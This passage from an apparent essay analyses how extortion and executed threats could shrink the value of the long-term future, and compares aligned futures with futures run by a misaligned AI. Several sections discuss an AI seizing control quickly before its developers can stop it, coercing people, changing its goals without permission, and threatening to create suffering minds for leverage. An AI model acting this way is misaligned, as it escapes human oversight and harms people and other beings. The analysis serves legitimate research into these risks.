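Suppose instead that people would have used only 10 percent of resources well and spent the rest on things of no value. Without threats, this future is worth 0.10. Threateners take 1 percent of all resources from the part that would have been wasted and use it at a badness ratio of five. This destroys nothing good but adds harm worth 0.05, which halves the future's value. In the efficient future, the same threats reduced value by only 6 percent.

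In general, the proportional loss is ek/g if people would have used a share g of resources well and executed threats draw only on the rest. Here the future becomes worse than nothing once e exceeds 2 percent. Capitulation also does proportionally more damage. If those who use their resources well hand over a tenth of them, the future loses a tenth of its value, even though they have given up only 1 percent of all resources.

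This matters because the future may well fall far short of its potential. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value was less than 1 percent of that potential. Forethought reports that he now puts it at 5 to 10 percent, presumably after allowing for threats.

An expected value of 10 percent could mean that people will use a tenth of all resources well, or that they will use everything well in one possible future in ten and the other nine will be worthless. In the second case, if threateners in every future spend 1 percent at a ratio of five, the expected loss is 51 percent. If they do so only in the good future, it is 6 percent.

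A reader commenting on Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012) gave one reason to expect threats mainly in good futures: threats to create vast suffering are most credible where some powerful group wants to create vast happiness, because such a group would make concessions to prevent the suffering. Such threats are pointless if the powerful care only about survival and reproduction. But threats also require a threatener with different aims. The futures most exposed to threats therefore seem to be mixed ones, where a minority uses its resources well among others who don't, and these resemble the case where half the value was lost. Forethought also thinks a mixture of this kind, with trade between the groups, is the most likely route to a very good future.

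### When value has a limit

The formula treats value as *linear* in resources, so settling twice as many galaxies equally well is twice as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider *bounded* views, on which goodness can approach a limit but never exceed it.

They illustrate the difference with a "common-sense utopia", a free, happy and wealthy society that never leaves the solar system. Someone with a linear view would think it almost worthless compared with a good civilisation spread across the roughly 10²² stars that humanity could reach. Someone with a bounded view might think it more than half as good as the best possible future. To that person, capitulation hardly matters, because a civilisation that lost half its stars would still have far more than it needed to get close to the maximum possible value.

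Executed threats are different, and how much they matter depends on whether one adds up goods and bads jointly or separately. Suppose, for illustration, that n units of good are worth n/(n + 1), so that one unit is worth 0.5 and no amount is worth more than 1, and that n units of bad are worth -n/(n + 1). We can then compare a future containing 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one containing 5 units of good and no bad.

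- *Joint addition* subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the rule. The mixed future has 9 net units and is worth 0.90, which beats 0.83 for the pure one.
- *Separate addition* applies the rule to goods and bads first, and then combines the results. The mixed future is worth 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, so the pure one is better.

Under separate addition, ten units of good are already so close to the limit that more good can't make up for even one unit of bad.

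The difference becomes extreme on a cosmic scale. Suppose each unit is a star system, and a civilisation fills all 10²² of them with good things. Under separate addition, if a threatener turned one of them into something equally bad, the future would lose half its value. If threateners used 1 percent of the star systems to carry out threats, the bads would also come very close to their limit and cancel the goods, so the loss would be about 100 percent.

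Under joint addition with a badness ratio of five, the same threats would leave a surplus of good equal to 94 percent of the stars, which is so far above what the civilisation needs that the loss is practically zero. With a ratio of a hundred, though, the bads would slightly outweigh the goods, and on such a scale even that small excess is enormous. So the loss jumps from almost nothing to more than 100 percent as e passes 1/(1 + k). MacAskill and Moorhouse count this against joint addition, because a single extra common-sense utopia could turn a future that was no better than extinction into a very good one.

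They also doubt that badness has a limit. However terrible a future is, it seems more suffering could always make it twice as bad. If badness did have a limit, then under separate addition, someone in a world near that limit would have reason to accept any amount of further suffering in exchange for a small good. But if only goodness is limited, the harm done with 1 percent of the stars could far outweigh all the good done with the rest.

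MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a future could still be *mostly great*, meaning at least half as good as the best feasible one, if executed threats took up a small but meaningful share of resources. The table shows their answers next to the losses in these invented examples.

| View of value | Prospect of a mostly great future | Loss when e is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, bads not much heavier | Uncertain | 6% (k = 5) |
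| Unbounded, bads much heavier | Unlikely | 101% (k = 100) |
| Bounded above, joint, bads not much heavier | Likely | About 0% (k = 5) |
| Bounded above, joint, bads much heavier | Unlikely | Over 100% (k = 100) |
| Bounded above and below, separate | Unlikely, with a net value of zero at most | About 100% |
| Bounded above only, separate | Unlikely, and probably worse than nothing | Far over 100% |

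The top row is "uncertain" mostly because groups with linear views may have little to trade, not because of threats. On a linear view, a mostly great future needs most resources to go to one very particular use, and different groups may want different uses. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings with both, but people who worship different gods cannot combine their worship so easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if nobody carried out threats, trade could produce a mostly great future on all the bounded views, and only the linear views would still be in doubt. Preventing threats therefore makes the greatest difference under separate addition.

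Many people with bounded views should still use something like the linear formula. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a short stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. The limit makes a practical difference only to someone who judges humanity's contribution by itself, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think leads to serious problems. But if the limit is universe-wide, the ratio in the formula could be very high. If goodness has a limit, badness has none, and the universe already contains plenty of good, then any good humanity adds counts for almost nothing, while any bad it adds counts in full.

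Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, proposes a different kind of limit. On this view, the first experiences of a given kind count almost fully, and near-copies count for less as their number grows. The draft treats good and bad experiences symmetrically and adds them up separately. A threatener who repeated one kind of torture on a vast scale would therefore do limited harm by this measure, while one who varied the torture would do far more. This is hard to accept, because the later victims would suffer just as much as the first. MacAskill acknowledges that the view has troubling implications in some very bad worlds, but he thinks any view will have similar ones unless it lets tiny chances of enormous outcomes override everything else.

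These disagreements could also make threats harder to prevent. Someone who adds jointly with a ratio of five would give up very little for a ban on threats, while someone who adds separately might give up almost anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure that any legal system could reliably prevent destructive threats while being stable and acceptable to everyone. Current laws forbid threats of violence, but they don't stop Bob from telling Alice he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if this distresses her. A threat to do something that only one moral view counts as terrible might look just as harmless to everyone else.

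### What supports a high or low badness ratio?

For happiness and suffering, the badness ratio k is the product of two numbers. The first is how much suffering a unit of resources can produce, relative to happiness. The second is how much a unit of suffering counts morally, relative to a unit of happiness. If the same resources can produce twice as much suffering as happiness, and each unit of suffering counts five times as much, k is ten.

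Shulman argued that the productive ratio is probably about one. He imagined some computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and others designed to produce as much pain. Both would need similar machinery for awareness, memory and decisions, so he saw no reason to expect a difference. In humans, the worst pain may well exceed the best pleasure, but Shulman attributed this to evolution. A deadly injury reduces an animal's chances of reproducing by more than one mating improves them. Designers of artificial minds would not face this constraint and could make pleasure as intense as pain.

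A reader objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so pleasure might be rarer and more delicate than pain and take more energy to maintain. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because the link helped animals survive, and that artificial minds need not copy it. This seems right, but it removes a reason to expect a difference without showing that pleasure and pain take equal amounts of energy.

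Knutsson (2017) doubts that comparing the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain is meaningful. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could answer without first defining a unit of each, and he thinks the same is true of pleasure and pain. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a subject can notice, but a machine built to maximise the number of those differences might not be suffering severely in any sense that matters. He adds that even if finished machines were equally efficient, machines for producing pain might be easier to build. Pain might also reach greater intensities than pleasure even if the total amounts were equal, which would matter to anyone who thinks extreme suffering is especially bad.

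On some views of happiness, even the best use of resources would produce almost no positive value, so the ratio would be extremely high or undefined. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* considers the idea that people mainly try to satisfy bothersome needs. If that is right, there may be nothing better than perfect contentment, just as some Epicureans held that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is absent. Someone who held this view would expect little positive value from the future even without threats.

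People can value happiness highly and still give suffering more weight, which MacAskill, for one, puts at four to ten times as much. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, presents an argument that some suffering is so deep that no amount of well-being could make up for it. Roughly, the argument is as follows:

1. Some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly not worth living.
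2. For any number of happy lives, adding enough lives that are slightly not worth living makes the whole combination worse than nothing.
3. The terrible lives are worse than that addition, however large it is. So they too would outweigh the happy lives, however many there were.

If this is correct and executed threats could produce suffering that deep and extensive, k has no upper limit and any such threat would make the future worse than nothing. For milder harms, k could still be modest. People with a linear view would avoid this conclusion by rejecting the first premise, because they think enough slight harms can be worse than any terrible one. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* raises a related possibility, that happiness and suffering belong on different scales, so more happiness is good but cannot cancel intense suffering. In that case, no single number could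 be k.

Shulman's argument reasonably supports a first guess that suffering and happiness take about the same resources to produce, but it doesn't address their moral weight. Arguments for a high ratio also affect the loss more than arguments for a low one. Lowering k from one to zero would reduce the loss at 1 percent only from 2 percent to 1 percent, while raising k to a thousand would increase it to 1,001 percent.

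### Why moral uncertainty does not simply average out

If we handle uncertainty about k by averaging the loss over its possible values, the result can depend mostly on values we consider unlikely. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that k is 1 and gives a 10 percent probability to its being 100. With e at 1 percent, the average loss is about 12 percent, six times the loss if k is 1. If she also gave a 1 percent probability to k being 10,000, that alone would add about 100 percentage points. If she gave any probability to k being infinite, the average would be infinite too.

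Averaging across views also requires a shared unit of value. Suppose she is evenly divided between ratios of 1 and 100. If she assumes that the best use of a unit of resources is equally good on both views, then the worst use is a hundred times worse on the view with the higher ratio. If she instead assumes that the worst use is equally bad on both, then the best use is only a hundredth as good on the view with the higher ratio. Both assumptions are consistent with the ratios, but they lead to very different losses.

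| What the two views have in common | Combined badness ratio | Loss when e is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best use | 50.5 | 51.5% |
| Gap between the best and worst uses | 2.9 | 3.9% |
| Badness of the worst use | 2.0 | 3.0% |

Each view determines how its own best and worst uses compare with each other, but not how its units compare with the other view's. She therefore cannot choose between these rows by thinking harder about happiness and suffering.

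MacAskill and Moorhouse find the same problem when they compare two plans. A cautious plan gives a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-best future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan gives a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. They divide their confidence equally among three views of value, one linear, one bounded in both directions, and one in which only goodness is bounded.

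If all three views agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction, because the view with no lower limit on value makes dystopia overwhelmingly bad. If the views are instead adjusted so that their values vary equally across possible outcomes, the two plans are nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly better.

A third method compares each pair of views using something they already agree about. For example, the linear view and the view that limits only goodness seem to agree on how bad suffering is. Measured in that common unit, the best future on the linear view is far better than any future on the other view, so this method strongly favours the ambitious plan.

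MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the method that fixes the gap between extinction and the best future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would then have had to cut the linear view's influence to less than a billionth of its former level on choices whose effects had not changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is absurd. They find both other methods more plausible but don't choose between them, and those two methods give different weights to a 10 percent risk of dystopia.

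## How large a discount has been defended, and is it larger for an AI-run civilisation?

Hardly anyone has published a number for the threat discount. The closest estimates come from a 2024 exchange between Greenblatt and Dai about a broader question, which Neyman had posed in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*. He asked whether a world with an aligned AI would be better, by people's own values, than one with an unaligned AI, and whether the unaligned world would be worth roughly nothing or still have substantial value.

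### What Greenblatt and Dai disagreed about

Greenblatt thought that a future controlled by misaligned AI would have some value, perhaps half from the AI's own goals and half from acausal trade, in which distant civilisations in effect give the AI something in return for doing things they care about. Dai replied that both halves could be negative. He was very uncertain, but guessed that a misaligned AI's control of the universe has negative expected value, partly because he gives some weight to moral views that focus on suffering.

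Greenblatt was more hopeful. He put the badness ratio at perhaps five, and expected threats and commitment races to destroy less value than acausal trade creates, because carrying out a threat wastes resources. He also thought his remedy for hasty commitments would probably work. He saw no strong reason to expect an AI to want something extremely bad for its own sake. He thought it would more likely want something worthless, and that any suffering it caused as a by-product would be much less bad, per unit of computing, than the best use would be good.

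Dai was less optimistic about commitment races, and less sure that the best and worst uses of resources are so evenly balanced. He also worried that other civilisations might contain AIs that outsiders could manipulate or take over by acausal means. An unaligned AI from Earth would then compete with better-intentioned civilisations for control of those AIs.

In his reply, Greenblatt gave the two figures that come closest to a threat discount. He thought extortion was unlikely to take more than 5 percent of usable resources, weighted by how much he cares about them. He guessed that the gains from trade are larger, perhaps 10 percent of the value of our universe. He called himself "wildly uncertain" about both and derived neither from a model. Dai offered no figures.

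### Extorted resources and executed threats

Greenblatt's 5 percent covers resources that change hands, not resources that threateners use to do harm. If the new owners waste what they take, the loss is 5 percent, and a 10 percent gain from trade more than makes up for it. If threats are carried out, the harm could turn that net gain into a net loss.

In Alice's original case, punishing a refusal uses a fifth as many resources as Alice demands. If extortioners took 5 percent of all resources on those terms, the resources they used for punishment would depend on how many targets gave in. The third column below uses Greenblatt's badness ratio of five, and the last column also includes his 10 percent gain from trade.

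| Share of targets who yield | Resources spent on executed threats | Loss from threats | Net effect with trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 0.1% | 5.7% | +4.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 1% | 11% | −1% |
| 1 in 6 | 5% | 35% | −25% |

With 5 percent extorted, executed threats that use only about 0.8 percent of resources would cancel the whole gain from trade. Greenblatt expects threateners to avoid such waste, which would put the outcome near the top row. But his extortion figure would be the same in all three rows.

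The 5 percent is also an average over many civilisations, and a young one may not be typical. If a tenth of civilisations lost half of what they owned and the rest lost nothing, the average would be 5 percent. A civilisation that had reason to think it was in the vulnerable tenth should expect to lose half.

### How far trade offsets the loss

Gains from trade do not reduce the threat discount, because a world without threats would have trade too. They matter when a civilisation decides whether to deal with others. Suppose its own resources are worth 1 and trade adds 0.1. If it could completely isolate itself, it would give up the 0.1 but lose nothing to threats, so it would lose at most 0.1 out of 1.1, or about 9 percent.

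But complete isolation may be impossible. A rival on Earth can use force, and a distant threatener that has misjudged its target can still do harm in its own region. A civilisation that ignored such a threat would keep its resources, but the threatener's victims would still suffer.

Trade within a civilisation could be worth far more than 10 percent. Forethought imagines a civilisation where most people want a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Both groups would then get almost everything they want, even if the minority started with very little.

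The gain is smaller when several groups want the distant galaxies for incompatible purposes. Forethought's rough guess is that if 1 person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people whose preferences are roughly linear in resources. If 1 person in 100 is an altruist, trade with easily satisfied groups might therefore raise the altruists' share of the galaxies from about 1 percent to about 10 percent, which would be a tenfold gain by their standards if they agreed on how to use them.

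A gain that large could outweigh quite heavy extortion. But the altruists would also have more to lose, and the groups they traded with would know what they cared about. At a ratio of five, threats executed with 2 percent of all resources would cancel all the good the altruists did with 10 percent of the galaxies.

### Estimates from 2025 and after

Shlegeris and Greenblatt returned to these questions in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, around the middle of 2025. Both work at Redwood Research, which mainly tries to reduce the risk of AI takeover. Greenblatt estimated that about 1/200 of the resources anyone ends up using, in this universe and others, goes to optimised suffering. He called this a depressing perspective and noted that people rarely discuss the future in such terms.

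At a badness ratio of five, that much suffering would cancel 2.5 percent of the value of the best possible future. The proportional loss could be much greater, because Greenblatt doesn't expect the best possible future. If humans stay in control and remain basically sane, and countries about as democratic as France control most resources, he expects the future to achieve 10 to 20 percent of the difference between a universe full of something worthless and the best achievable one. Most of the shortfall comes from people not thinking carefully about what to do, so it belongs in V₀, the value before any threat discount.

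If those percentages don't already allow for the suffering, a loss of 2.5 points would remove between an eighth and a quarter of the future's value. Greenblatt did not do this calculation, and he gave the ratio of five a year earlier. His 1/200 also covers suffering from every cause, including cruelty for its own sake, and averages over civilisations quite unlike ours, so it would be a poor estimate of executed threats alone. But it suggests that someone who isn't very worried about threats can still expect a lot of suffering to be inflicted deliberately.

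Shlegeris and Greenblatt also ranked the factors they thought would most affect how well the future goes. Shlegeris tentatively put acausal risks third, ahead of the question of which humans end up in control. Greenblatt placed them among a long tail of lesser problems and said they were "probably fine", though he thought it too strong to say that he didn't know what could go wrong. Both thought the problem might still be worth working on. Greenblatt had heard that Yudkowsky and Soares think acausal trade is very unlikely to go badly, but he didn't quite understand why.

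Others give no number. Forethought says that spending even a small share of resources on carrying out threats could lose most of the future's value, but it does not estimate that share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not studied threats in depth, despite their importance. MacAskill puts the future's expected value at 5 to 10 percent if humanity survives, but he doesn't break this down by cause, so the figure doesn't show how much he subtracts for threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on surrogate goals and AI conflict explains how losses could arise and how to limit them, but it doesn't estimate the total either.

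Forethought says so little is public partly because learning about threats can make them more likely, which makes researchers hesitant to publish. The people who have thought most about the size of the discount may therefore be the least willing to discuss it, so the lack of large published estimates is only weak evidence that the discount is small.

Soto and *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* both give probabilities that capable agents could avoid commitment races, but the discount also depends on how much of the future's value a failure would destroy. A 50 percent chance of failure implies a discount of 1 percent if failure would destroy 2 percent of that value, and 25 percent if it would destroy half.

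### When a small chance dominates

The expected loss can be large even if threats will probably do little damage. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a bad regime, in which 20 percent of all resources go permanently to carrying out threats. At a ratio of five, each unit of resources used this way loses 6 units of value, 1 for the good it could have done and 5 for the harm it does. The bad regime therefore loses 120 percent of the future's value. At a 10 percent probability, that is an expected loss of 12 percent, even if nobody carries out a threat in the other 90 percent of cases.

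If threateners in those other cases spent half a percent of resources, as in Greenblatt's figure for suffering, they would add only 2.7 points to the expected loss. The most likely loss would then be 3 percent, but the expected loss would be 14.7 percent, more than four-fifths of it from the unlikely regime. Someone could therefore believe both that threats will probably be a minor problem and that the discount is well above 10 percent.

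The next table gives the expected loss for other probabilities and shares, still assuming a ratio of five and no threats outside the bad regime.

| Chance of the bad regime | 5% of resources | 20% of resources | 50% of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% | 12% | 30% |
| 30% | 9% | 36% | 90% |

The expected loss in the middle column is below 1 percent only if the chance of the bad regime is below 1 in 120, and putting it that low requires a lot of confidence about agents that nobody has observed. The expected loss also depends on the badness ratio. The original 12 percent falls to 4 percent with a ratio of one and rises to 202 percent with a ratio of a hundred.

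But ordinary extortion would rarely lead agents to spend 20 percent of all resources on hurting each other. On Alice's terms, threateners who spent that much on punishment would have to collect another 20 percent to break even, and those who could stop would do so long before then. The bad regime therefore probably requires agents that can't stop, because they bound themselves permanently before learning about each other's commitments. Anyone who thinks capable agents will avoid such commitments can reasonably choose a probability far below 10 percent. Dai's pessimism about commitment races would support a higher one.

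### Proportional and fixed losses

How these losses affect the choice between an aligned future and an AI-run one depends on how much each future loses. In 2024, Greenblatt guessed that human control would achieve about two-thirds of the value of a future he controlled himself, and AI control about a ninth. He set trade aside and had very little confidence in either number. On these figures, an AI-run future is worth about a sixth as much as a human-run one. This section uses round values, before any threats, of 1 for the aligned future and 0.2 for the AI-run one.

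| Loss from threats | Aligned | AI-run | AI-run as a share of aligned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 10% from each | 0.90 | 0.18 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 0.1 from each | 0.90 | 0.10 | 11% | 0.80 |
| 0.1 from the aligned future only | 0.90 | 0.20 | 22% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 from aligned, 0.3 from AI-run | 0.90 | −0.10 | below zero | 1.00 |

The value of preventing an AI takeover is the gap in value between an aligned future and an AI-run one. If both futures lose 10 percent of their value, the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.72, so preventing a takeover becomes a tenth less valuable. If both lose a fixed 0.1, the gap stays at 0.80.

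The ratio matters when extinction, worth zero here, is another possible outcome. Without threats, a gamble between an aligned future and extinction is better than a guaranteed AI-run future if the chance of the aligned future is above 20 percent. A proportional discount doesn't change that threshold, but a fixed loss of 0.1 lowers it to about 11 percent. In the last row, the AI-run future is worse than extinction.

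The discount can also affect what people should work on in the aligned case. Neyman later estimated a 75 percent chance of avoiding AI takeover and, if it is avoided, a 20 percent chance that the future goes extremely well. He thinks most of the future's value lies in those extremely good outcomes, so he multiplies the two to get 0.15. If threats took 10 percent of that value, 0.135 would remain. Preventing that loss would be worth as much as raising the chance of avoiding takeover from 75 to about 83 percent.

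### What a threatener could do to each civilisation

Capitulation comes closest to a proportional loss. If an AI uses resources only a fifth as well as an aligned civilisation would, it loses only a fifth as much value when an extortioner takes and wastes them. Capitulation could even improve an AI-run future. If the AI hands a tenth of its resources to agents who use them half as well as possible, the future's value rises from 0.20 to 0.23, though the AI regards the transfer as a loss.

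The contrast is sharper for executed threats, because a threatener tries to do whatever its target would hate. If an AI wants only paperclips, the threatener will destroy paperclips, which nobody with human values has reason to mind. From a human point of view, the AI's goals work like a perfect surrogate goal. An aligned civilisation hates suffering, so a threatener would try to cause suffering. This may be why Kokotajlo worried that we might wish we had built an AI that wanted only paperclips.

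This argument applies less well to an AI whose values partly overlap with ours. An AI trained on human writing might dislike suffering almost as much as people do, but spend most of its resources on things that people find worthless. Threateners could then use suffering against it as effectively as against an aligned civilisation, and the same absolute harm would be subtracted from a much smaller total value. This is the row where each future loses 0.1, which halves the value of the AI-run one. Greenblatt expected half of an AI-run future's value to come from the AI's own goals, and the overlap that gives those goals some value could also give threateners something to target.

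The other half of Greenblatt's estimate, the part from acausal trade, is also easy to lose. Suppose an AI-run future is worth 0.1 by itself and gains 0.1 from trade, while an aligned future is worth 1 and also gains 0.1. If fear of extortion halves the gains from trade, each future loses 0.05, which is a quarter of the AI-run future's value but less than 5 percent of the aligned one's. As Greenblatt pointed out on the podcast, trade also raises the value of a future run by an AI that wants something worthless.

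Trade might even turn into extortion. An AI that has no interest in happiness or suffering might create happy minds because a distant civilisation will give it something in return. It could also threaten to create miserable ones if that would get it more. If the distant civilisation rewards offers and reliably refuses threats, the AI gains more by making offers. But if the civilisation sometimes gives in, the AI has reason to make threats, and carrying them out could do far more harm than the trade did good.

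### Which would handle threats better?

An AI-run civilisation might be more prone to bad commitments. Greenblatt notes that the relevant AIs are those that succeed in taking power, which is evidence about their values. An AI that has just seized control has probably acted quickly, perhaps before rivals or its developers could stop it, and the same tendency would be dangerous in a commitment race. It may also have won control by coercing people and expect coercion to keep working against more capable opponents.

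An AI-run civilisation might also have some advantages. Nobody could order it to pay a ransom, whereas an aligned AI might have to obey people who ordered it to pay. Kokotajlo also worries about this danger. An AI-run civilisation could adopt a surrogate goal without anyone's permission, while developers might forbid an aligned AI to change its goals. An AI that had taken over by strategic skill might be good at judging whether others would carry out their threats. Both kinds of civilisation could consult superintelligent advisers, but the aligned one would need to persuade its people to follow the advice.

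The size of the discount depends heavily on how many agents share power. A single AI with one set of goals has no rivals at home to threaten it, and it can wait before dealing with anyone in space. An aligned civilisation made up of many groups with different values faces threats among those groups as well as from outside. But those groups can also trade, and Forethought warns that if only a few people hold power, the best moral views are less likely to have a supporter when groups bargain. Several misaligned AIs that divided the world between them would have the same internal conflicts, probably without the shared human habits that help to limit such conflicts.

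These considerations don't clearly show that either side would have more skill or restraint. The difference in what threateners would attack seems more important. If the AI has thoroughly alien goals, this difference suggests that threats *against* an AI-run civilisation would destroy less of what humans value than threats against an aligned one, in absolute terms and probably also as a proportion.

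### Harm to other civilisations

The losses could be much larger if one also counts threats made *by* an AI-run civilisation. If people with the correct moral view are less willing to make threats, as Forethought suggests, an aligned civilisation might not make threats that a misaligned AI would. The misaligned AI's threats would involve suffering if its targets cared about suffering, regardless of its own goals.

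An AI-run civilisation would not need to carry out many threats to lose all its value. At a badness ratio of five, a civilisation worth 0.2 would be worth nothing overall if it spent 4 percent of its resources on carrying out threats, even if it would otherwise have wasted those resources. If it spent 6 percent, its value would be −0.1, as in the last row of the comparison with aligned futures.

Dai also argues more broadly that our universe may be such a small part of reality that most of the good or harm done by humanity's descendants comes from their acausal influence on other civilisations. He expects an aligned civilisation to have a good influence and an unaligned AI to have a bad one. Any value the AI created in our universe through trade might then be tiny compared with the damage it did elsewhere.

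Greenblatt objected that the smallness of our universe doesn't support this conclusion. Distant civilisations will change their behaviour for us only as far as they care about what we do with our resources. If our region is a millionth of everything, what we do at home matters little, but others also have little reason to change their behaviour for us, so the value of influencing them shrinks along with the value of what we do at home.

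He agreed, for a different reason, that influence elsewhere could still matter most. Consider two civilisations that each care ten times as much about the other's region as about their own. Each gets 1 unit of value if both act for themselves at home, and 10 if each acts on the other's behalf. Nine-tenths of the possible value depends on their cooperation, however small the regions are. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that differences of this kind make acausal trade the main source of value or harm. They increase the scope for extortion as well as trade, because a threat to damage the region a civilisation cares more about would also be ten times as powerful.

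Greenblatt used his two figures to argue that the vulnerable AIs matter less than Dai feared. If at most 5 percent of resources are open to extortion, competition for them matters less than gains from trade worth 10 percent. On the scale used above, an unaligned AI that took and wasted resources worth 0.05 would reduce its total value from 0.20 to 0.15. The reduction would be smaller if another extortioner would have taken those resources anyway. This argument relies on the same uncertain 5 percent and again leaves out the harm to targets who refuse.

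Whether an AI-run future is better than none also depends on its effects on other civilisations. Greenblatt thought that control by misaligned AI is probably somewhat worse than having no spacefaring civilisation from Earth, because aliens might otherwise settle the same galaxies, but considerably better than leaving those galaxies unused forever. If aliens would reach half of the resources and use them half as well as possible, leaving the galaxies to them would be worth 0.25, slightly more than the AI's 0.20. A loss of 0.1 from threats for the AI would widen the difference, but the aliens might also make threats and be no better at avoiding bad commitments.
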